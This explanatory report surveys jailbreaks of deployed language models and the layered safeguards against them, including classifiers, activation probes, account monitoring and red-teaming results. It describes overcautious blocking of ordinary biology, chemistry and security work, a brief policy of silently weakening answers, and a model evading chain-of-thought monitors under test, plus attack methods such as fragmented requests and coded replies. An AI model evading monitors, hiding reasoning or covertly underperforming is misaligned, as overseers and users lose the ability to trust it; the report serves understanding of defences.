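# Safeguards against jailbreaking deployed language models, and why they are hard to enforce worldwide

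## What a jailbreak is and who can stop one

Large language models are programs that write text, and increasingly carry out tasks, in response to written requests. They learn from enormous collections of documents, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. The companies that offer them to the public therefore use safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning the accounts of people who keep making them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains the help they are meant to block.

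Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts them by what they obtain. A minor jailbreak gets a reply that is very unlikely to do harm and that the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour, which may be harmful. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. It has to keep producing accurate, harmful information over many exchanges with the model, so a single toxic reply does not count. This matters because building a weapon or breaking into a network takes many steps, and an attacker who needs a new trick for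 each one may well give up. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, then its new flagship, but earlier that month its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had said that someone would likely find one eventually.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, in which a third party diverts a model from its user's request by planting text where the model will read it, such as on a web page.

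### Why a refusal can give way

A model acquires knowledge and learns how to respond to users in separate stages of training. In pretraining, it learns subjects such as chemistry, biology and programming by predicting the next piece of text across at least hundreds of millions of documents. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good replies, including refusals, and rewards the kinds of reply that people or other AI systems prefer. Post-training makes refusal likely but does not remove what the model learned in pretraining. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, concedes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities intact.

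In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-training changes where a model stores facts, using two families of small models. They gave each model pairs of statements, one true and one false, and copied internal states from the true run into the false one. The places where copying flipped the model's verdict show where it stores the fact. In the Llama family, the maps of these places were nearly identical for the original model and the fully post-trained one, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. The internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones did change. The experiment used harmless facts, such as which country a city is in, so it supports the view that post-training leaves knowledge in place but doesn't directly test dangerous knowledge.

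If refusal is a tendency, a prompt can push against it. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early and influential analysis, names two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can set the first lesson against the second. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) added that safety training mostly alters the first few words of a reply, so a model that starts to answer without refusing tends to continue.

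Better training makes models harder to jailbreak, but it can also make them refuse more harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small models to refuse by three different methods and tried 2,000 adversarial prompts on each. The most effective method, which teaches a model to prefer good replies over bad ones, cut the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests on which a jailbreak obtains real help) from 59% to 3% on Google's Gemma. The rate was still 22% on Meta's Llama and 19% on Alibaba's Qwen. After this training, all three models also refused about a third of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. These models have eight or nine billion parameters and had modest training. The leading developers put far more work into theirs, so the percentages do not apply to their models, but the trade-off probably does.

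A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology texts of concern out of the pretraining data. The resulting models knew much less about the filtered topics and were otherwise as capable, but they could still use such information when a user supplied it. Filtering can only go so far, because much biology and most security knowledge also has good uses. Developers therefore mostly assume that someone will eventually jailbreak the model, and they add other checks around it.

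### The path of a request

The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the deployer builds a product on it. One company can hold all three roles, as Anthropic does when it offers Claude in its own app. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, lists more roles, from cloud providers to app stores and the public. It focuses mainly on developers because they know the model best and can act earliest.

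Suppose a small firm builds a coding assistant on a model it rents through a cloud service, and someone types a request into the assistant. Checks are possible at seven points.

1. The account comes before any request. The deployer decides who may use the assistant, and the developer or the host decides who may rent the model at all.
2. The product receives the text. The deployer can screen it, add standing instructions that keep the model to coding, and restrict the tools that the model can reach.
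3. The hosting service can filter incoming text. The host sets the defaults and may let the deployer change them.
4. A safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or replies and blocks those it judges harmful, can stop the request before the model answers. For the most capable closed models, this is normally the developer's own system.
5. The model can refuse, because the developer trained it to. While it composes a reply, an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states instead of its text) can raise an alarm. Only a company with access to those internals can install one, which means the developer or a host that holds the weights.
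6. The reply travels back the same way. The developer's classifier can cut it off partway through, and the host and the deployer can each filter what remains.
7. Records stay behind after the reply. Whoever keeps them, usually the developer or the host, can search them for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly for this purpose.

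Who controls each point depends on the contract as much as on the technology. Microsoft's Foundry service sells access to Claude, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the models, whether on its own machines or on Microsoft's, and reviews whatever its safety systems flag. Anthropic is therefore both developer and host. According to Microsoft's documentation, Fable 5 has additional classifiers on requests and replies, and Anthropic alone decides who gets Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. What happens to a blocked request can still depend on how the customer accesses the model. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it said that blocked requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Through Foundry, the product instead receives a refusal signal, and the deployer has to decide what to do next.

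Hosts' own filters tend not to target the most serious misuse. Microsoft's filter for models on Foundry looks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, Microsoft also screens for protected material and for attacks through the user's prompt, and customers can reconfigure the filters for each deployment. Neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks has its own category, so a deployer who keeps the default settings still relies on the developer for the most serious cases.

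Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The download includes the trained refusal, which the new owner can remove, but not the developer's account checks, classifiers, probes and records. A commercial host or a deployer may still add its own filters, but a person who runs the model on a private machine is host, deployer and user at once and faces no one else's checks.

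### The harms that get the strongest protection

Developers' strongest safeguards target cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often with explosives added to the list. The Frontier Model Forum singles out these areas because advanced capabilities in them could lead to severe harm to many people, and because a model might lower the barriers that now keep most people from causing such harm. The concern is uplift, the help that a model gives a malicious user beyond what other available tools already give.

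Concern that models could help novices make weapons became concrete in 2025, when three developers issued warnings that O'Brien and colleagues collect. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI chose to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind thought that one of its models might reach the level the company defines as critical within the next few months. All three acted on a possibility, and none had shown that its model enabled a novice to make a working weapon. NIST notes that such harms usually also require materials, equipment and physical work, so controls on those may matter more than anything done to the model.

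Cyberattacks pose a different difficulty because defenders, who want to fix flaws in software, look for the same flaws that attackers want to use. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic observes that a legitimate break-in test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The text of a request seldom settles either point. Anthropic chose to block such work on Fable 5 for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to users it could trust.

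Tests reflect this concentration of effort. Davies reports that the UK team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological requests its safeguards covered, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile is therefore poor evidence about its defences against weapons requests, and a refusal of a weapons request is poor evidence about its other defences.

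### The 2024 baseline and the need for assurance

Not long ago, even simple attacks worked on nearly every model. In May 2024 AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI (then the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute), published tests of four unnamed leading models. Its researchers asked each model harmful questions, some from a public test set and some private ones they had written. They asked first without an attack and then with a basic one, which they had tuned on a small sample of questions and checked on others. Without the attack, most models rarely complied, although one answered 28% of the private questions. With it, every model gave a harmful answer to almost every question at least once in five tries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the share of questions at 90 to 100%.

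That figure counts the most compliant of five answers, so the rate for a single try would be lower. It is still damning, because a malicious user can ask again. The attacks also did not seem to make the models less capable, since their accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects did not drop substantially. Defences have since changed. By the time of Davies's talk, the team needed hours rather than minutes to break the best-defended models, but it had still broken every one it tried.

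The usual way for an outsider to know that a defence has improved is assurance, which means evidence, checked by someone other than the maker, that a safeguard does what its maker claims. A company's own word is not enough, partly because the company earns money from the release and chooses which tests to run and report. Honest companies also miss weaknesses. Davies's team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, and then worked with both companies on fixes. The public record is little help to a customer or a regulator, because company reports can make jailbreaking look very hard while social media posts make it look trivial. According to NIST, few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions.

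An outside test is not by itself an assurance of safety. AISI wrote in 2024 that its work offered no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". It also withheld the models' names, so no customer could have acted on the results. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement is stronger evidence than the company's opinion alone, but it was reported in Anthropic's own announcement, which did not describe what the researchers had tried.

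## The case that layered defences make jailbreaks too costly

Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to stop every jailbreak. They argue that safeguards can still prevent most serious misuse if the jailbreaks people find either unblock little or take great effort to produce, and if the company can quickly spot anyone using one. Anthropic set out this position in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant, so it had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very hard to produce and to catch successful ones through monitoring. OpenAI takes a similar view in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model it released that September. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort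 finding them. Both companies call this approach defence in depth, which means using several safeguards together so that the failure of one does not leave the whole system unprotected.

Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, came to a similar view more recently. Gleave has worked for a decade on making AI systems withstand attack and used to be pessimistic about stopping people who want to do as much harm as possible. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Gleave, attributes the change to new ways of monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states, and to the strong defences that OpenAI and Anthropic already run against weapons requests. Gleave's optimism depends on careful deployment, since FAR.AI could still find broad jailbreaks for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for a few hundred dollars in usage fees.

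Layered defences protect much better against a novice than against a state, because they work by increasing the time and money a jailbreak takes. A novice who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, and each blocked attempt adds to a record that the company can search. A state intelligence service could pay for months of expert work and hundreds of accounts.

### Checks on a single exchange

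Refusal training is the only safeguard inside the model itself. Because attackers can write prompts to try to get around trained refusals, OpenAI trains its models on such attacks as well as on plain harmful requests. Other AI models write the attacks, and the new model learns to refuse them. To test whether the model had learned to refuse only those attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests from an attacker not used in training. GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates. On a separate set of severe biological requests, with no other safeguards active, OpenAI scored its replies 0.998 out of 1 for safety, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for answering harmless biology requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

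An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can catch a plain request for a weapon, which the model would probably refuse anyway, but it is more useful against an attacker who wants the reply disguised so that later checks miss it. The attacker normally has to ask for the disguise in the request, where the classifier can look for it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's approach to filtering, one job of the input classifier is to block attempts to get around the output classifier.

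Many current models also write a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read it. If a model has to decipher a disguised request, it may write the plain version in its chain of thought, where the monitor can find it. OpenAI runs such a monitor on GPT-6 Astra in most settings where the model uses tools, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation. But it looks for cases where the model departs from its user's instructions, for example by making destructive changes the user did not request, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user asked. OpenAI has a separate monitor for misuse, which it describes as working on prompts and on what the model generates.

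Reading the chain of thought may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers pushed it to. The next version was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. After reviewing that version's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the method soon to have little value where it matters. These tests involve a model hiding its own conduct on instruction, so they do not show that a jailbreaker could make a model hide a user's purpose, but they do weaken one of the reasons for Gleave's optimism.

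An activation probe reads the model's internal states. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, every processing layer in the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any total z into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and 3 gives about 95%. Developers find w and b by training the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless.

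Probes add almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a network with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic adds in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations.

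A probe that scores a reply as it is being generated is hard to train, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, which keeps a single spike from blocking a reply. Without these two changes, more attacks got through.

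Users see a reply appear a few words at a time, so an output classifier scores each partial version and cuts the text off once the score crosses a threshold. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also stops sending text to the user if activation classifiers detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming. A separate check examines the text during this pause, and the system then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. OpenAI also scans all conversations in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether the subject falls under biology and chemistry or under cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner identifies which type of threat the reply involves, if any, and blocks high-risk replies.

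A blocked request can go to a weaker model, as it does on Fable 5. The fallback was Opus 4.8 at first, but by the time Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* it was Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so can't help a malicious user as much. According to Anthropic's launch text, quoted in the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. Anthropic later applied the same fallback to a safeguard that covers work on building frontier language models. The fallback does nothing against a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, because it happens only when they fire. It helps indirectly, because honest users still get a competent answer after a mistaken block, which lets Anthropic set the classifiers more strictly.

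### Checks that take days or weeks

A patient attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Checks on single exchanges won't reliably catch this, so developers also watch accounts. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access (a version with fewer restrictions for vetted users), limit the account's access to advanced capabilities, or ban it. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on in these cases. The model then declines most cybersecurity work that could serve either attack or defence. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so OpenAI can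 act against one user without cutting off the others.

Account monitoring depends on records. Anthropic admits that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 hurts it with customers, but it wants the data to research and respond to jailbreaks. With a month of records, a company that learns of a new technique can check whether anyone has already used it, rather than only watch for it from then on. OpenAI retains nothing from some customers, as it promised them, even for the monitor that looks for models departing from instructions. As a result, it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. The monitor also cannot connect some requests into a single sequence, because they arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones.

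Finally, developers patch the jailbreaks they learn about. This matters because the only hard part of a jailbreak is discovering it. Once someone publishes a technique, anyone can simply copy it until the developer blocks it. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full record of each attack so that staff can reproduce it, and it reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that the fixes still work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks itself, found some that produced help with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and added defences against them. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, and much of the internal testing drew on information outsiders do not have, including the model's chain of thought and OpenAI's safeguard policies. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak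 that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is some evidence that new jailbreaks have become hard to find, although OpenAI did not say how much of the computing it took to find the ones that worked.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they start from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. A language model uses the rules to write many synthetic examples, some acceptable and some not. The developers make altered copies of these examples so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. They also add a lot of harmless text so that the classifier learns not to flag text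 just because it contains an alarming word.

Training on this material turns a language model into a filter that scores text for harm, and the developers choose the score at which it blocks. In many of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that each filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also block more honest users. When a new threat appears, the developers can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter without retraining the main model.

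The 2025 version had one classifier for requests and another for replies. According to Anthropic, together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also offered outsiders a reward for breaking the system, and they found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and replies separately. Some attacks broke a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble. Others had the model reply in coded language that looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the request. These attacks also made the model worse at science. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level biology, chemistry and physics, dropped from 74% to as low as 32% under some of them. This helps the defender, because an attacker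 gains little from a model that gets most of the chemistry wrong. But the damage varied by technique, and Anthropic expects attackers to find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request that led to it. A reply in code may look harmless by itself, but its meaning is clear from the request that set up the code. In red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the system), testers found serious jailbreaks at less than half the previous rate, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

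To save computing, the developers added a lightweight classifier that screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a more compute-intensive classifier. If the first classifier wrongly flagged an exchange, the second checked it before anything was refused, so the developers could make the first very sensitive. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut the computation needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The lightweight classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it ran on every exchange.

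The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. The team tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract weapons information and whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. The best probe performed almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together stopped more attacks than either did alone. In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

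The paper compares the three new designs with the team's own rebuild of the 2025 system:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
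| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold cut in computing, measured from the exchange classifier at its most compute-intensive to the final system. Compared with the 2025 design, the cut is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 starting in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement is closer to a third. The two intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The rate is also a poor guide to Fable 5, where up to 5% of sessions involved a fallback at launch. The two figures measure different things,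 since a session can contain many requests, but Fable 5's classifiers clearly trigger far more readily.

For the red-teaming, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to anyone who could find a single technique that got the model to answer eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five of the eight questions answered, and a universal jailbreak as one that gets all eight answered. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

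This is a strong result, but it has two limits. First, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version is closely related, so a similar effort might well break it too. Second, if attempts are treated as independent, one discovery in 198,000 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The rates for all four systems in the table fall within that range, so the red-teaming shows that serious jailbreaks were rare for all of them but not that the last system is safer than the others.

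### How much several layers add

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and any one of them can block a request. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one filter.

Most real systems fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. For example, three filters might each miss 10% of attacks, including the same 2% that use a disguise none of them can recognise. Each filter then misses about 8.2% of the other 98%. If those failures are independent, all three filters miss about 0.05% of attacks by chance. Adding the 2% gives a total of about 2.05%, some twenty times the 0.1% that would get through if all failures were independent. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would reduce the total only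 to about 2.0%. Once filters are reasonably good, a developer gains much more from adding one that fails on different attacks than from adding another of the same kind.

Multiplying the filters' miss rates works only if each filter can block a request by itself. In the 2026 system, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe sends on, so any attack the probe misses gets through, however good the second classifier is. If each missed 10% of attacks independently and a block required both to flag the attack, 19% would get through. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, and it sends on about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally refuses. Running the two in sequence saves computing and means fewer wrongful refusals for honest users. The extra protection comes from combining their scores.

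Attackers can also repeat a failed attack. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. If the company bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Account monitoring therefore makes the other layers more effective even if it never detects a harmful reply, as long as the attacker cannot easily open new accounts.

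Filters are more likely to fail independently when they work from different evidence. An exchange classifier uses text, while a probe uses the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. This was true even though the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, and the probe's labels came from another classifier. Separate training may also help. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the training that teaches its model to refuse biological requests, so that their failures will be less alike.

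Other causes can defeat several layers at once. If the written rules leave out a dangerous activity, every filter trained on them will probably miss it. A software fault can disable a good classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such faults had in effect created jailbreaks during their work. Attackers also look for weaknesses that the layers share, so tests on a fixed set of old attacks may understate how often a new attacker will get past several layers.

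A test of GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 found one layer of defence failing while another held. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with and without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models. Every variant with the full set of safeguards refused these requests throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Layering worked here as its supporters say it should, but a test of the complete system alone would have missed the fault, and the model would have been released with its classifiers as the main protection against such requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing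 safeguards both singly and together for this reason.

### The layers on recent models

The three leading American developers describe broadly similar layers of defence, but in very different amounts of detail. Google (2026) lists two kinds of model training, one on example replies and one using rewards. It also lists safety filters outside the model and extra instructions that apply under certain conditions.

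GPT-6 Astra's layered defences have the fullest public description. They consist of refusal training with an optional stricter setting, activation classifiers, the two-step scan of conversations, action against accounts, and trusted access for vetted users. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted its refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A model's trained resistance can evidently weaken from one version to the next, which is another reason to keep filters outside the model.

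Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that run alongside the model, backed by the fallback and data retention. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak at its highest severity level. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests.

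## The case that safeguards burden honest users and still fail

Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless work, and the people affected are seldom attackers. Since Fable 5 came out in June 2026, security engineers, biologists and independent testers have complained that its safeguards obstruct ordinary and even protective work, while people skilled enough to be dangerous can get around them.

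Herman Õunapuu, a senior product engineer, gives an example in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the blog ./techtipsy. Õunapuu asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product that Õunapuu was responsible for. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. Õunapuu finished the job with open-weight models on European servers, including the Chinese GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. Õunapuu wrote that criminals don't "need to ask for approval."

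Independent red-teamers provide some of the evidence that safeguards fail. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that one of them, known as Pliny, broke Fable 5 soon after its launch. Matthias Urlichs, a commenter on the post, was not surprised, because Pliny had already beaten "just about every model out there". But he doubted that it meant much, since hardly anyone else has the tools and experience to do the same. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. Stronger evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which in February 2026 announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

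The two complaints are more serious in combination. A filter is most useful against people who could cause harm with the model's answer but can't get past the filter. If most people who could cause harm can also get past the filter, it stops few real threats while still blocking some honest users by mistake.

### Why most blocks fall on honest users

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter mostly blocks honest users. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, close to the refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its 2026 classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests come from honest users.

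At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same filter blocks about 100,000 harmless requests to stop the same 99 harmful ones, so 99.9% of its blocks fall on honest users. Catching more of the harmful requests hardly changes that share. If a filter caught all 100 but wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests, 98% of its blocks would again fall on honest users. To reduce the share to half, the filter would have to wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

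The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, and the figure of 100 is an assumption. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, honest users would receive about a third of the blocks at the 0.05% rate.

A high share of wrong blocks also doesn't by itself make a filter bad. If each wrong block wastes five minutes of somebody's time, 5,000 of them waste about 420 hours and 100,000 waste about 8,300. Either would be a small loss if the filter prevented an epidemic. Critics answer that few of the 99 requests would have led to anything so serious, and that a determined sender can rephrase the request or use another model.

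An average rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose biologists sent 10,000 of the 10 million requests, and all 5,000 wrongly blocked requests were theirs. Half of their requests would fail and nobody else would notice a problem, but the company could still truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

Some of Fable 5's blocks on harmless work are deliberate. After relaunching the model in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not stop, in four categories:

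| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
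| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The first category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could hide from security software. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers much more than defenders and is often used in real attacks. The last category includes fixing a flaw that someone has already found, so by this list a block like Õunapuu's is a mistake.

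Many of the blocks in the third category come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also weakens minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only harmless material that it was blocking as a precaution. However, the margin also blocks users who want that harmless material.

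In June 2026, a change to Fable 5's safeguards increased the burden on honest users. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops their technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which interrupts programmers more often. Yet Anthropic had concluded that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and nothing especially dangerous.

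Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), which would be 3,000 of the 10 million requests in the example above. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, calls it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that the policy would spoil academic tests of the model and leave users unable to trust its answers.

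Anthropic reversed course the next day and made these blocks visible. It explained, in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and so catch fewer honest users by mistake. Anthropic called the choice to hide the blocks "the wrong tradeoff". The hidden version probably did interrupt fewer people, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model or the safeguard was responsible.

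### How often harmless work was blocked

Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to the older Opus 4.8, but that figure is an average over all kinds of use. Outside testers found much higher rates in some subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a roundup of their results, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long practical tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

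Vals AI's scores show how an average can hide the concentration of blocks in certain fields. Its overall index for Fable 5 was 75.1% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.9% when every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5 from 93% to 56%, and from second place to 94th. A chemist would constantly run into safeguards that a typical office worker might never encounter.

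The blocks also reached schoolwork. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 blocked 43:

- all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes
- 11 in virology
- 9 in college chemistry
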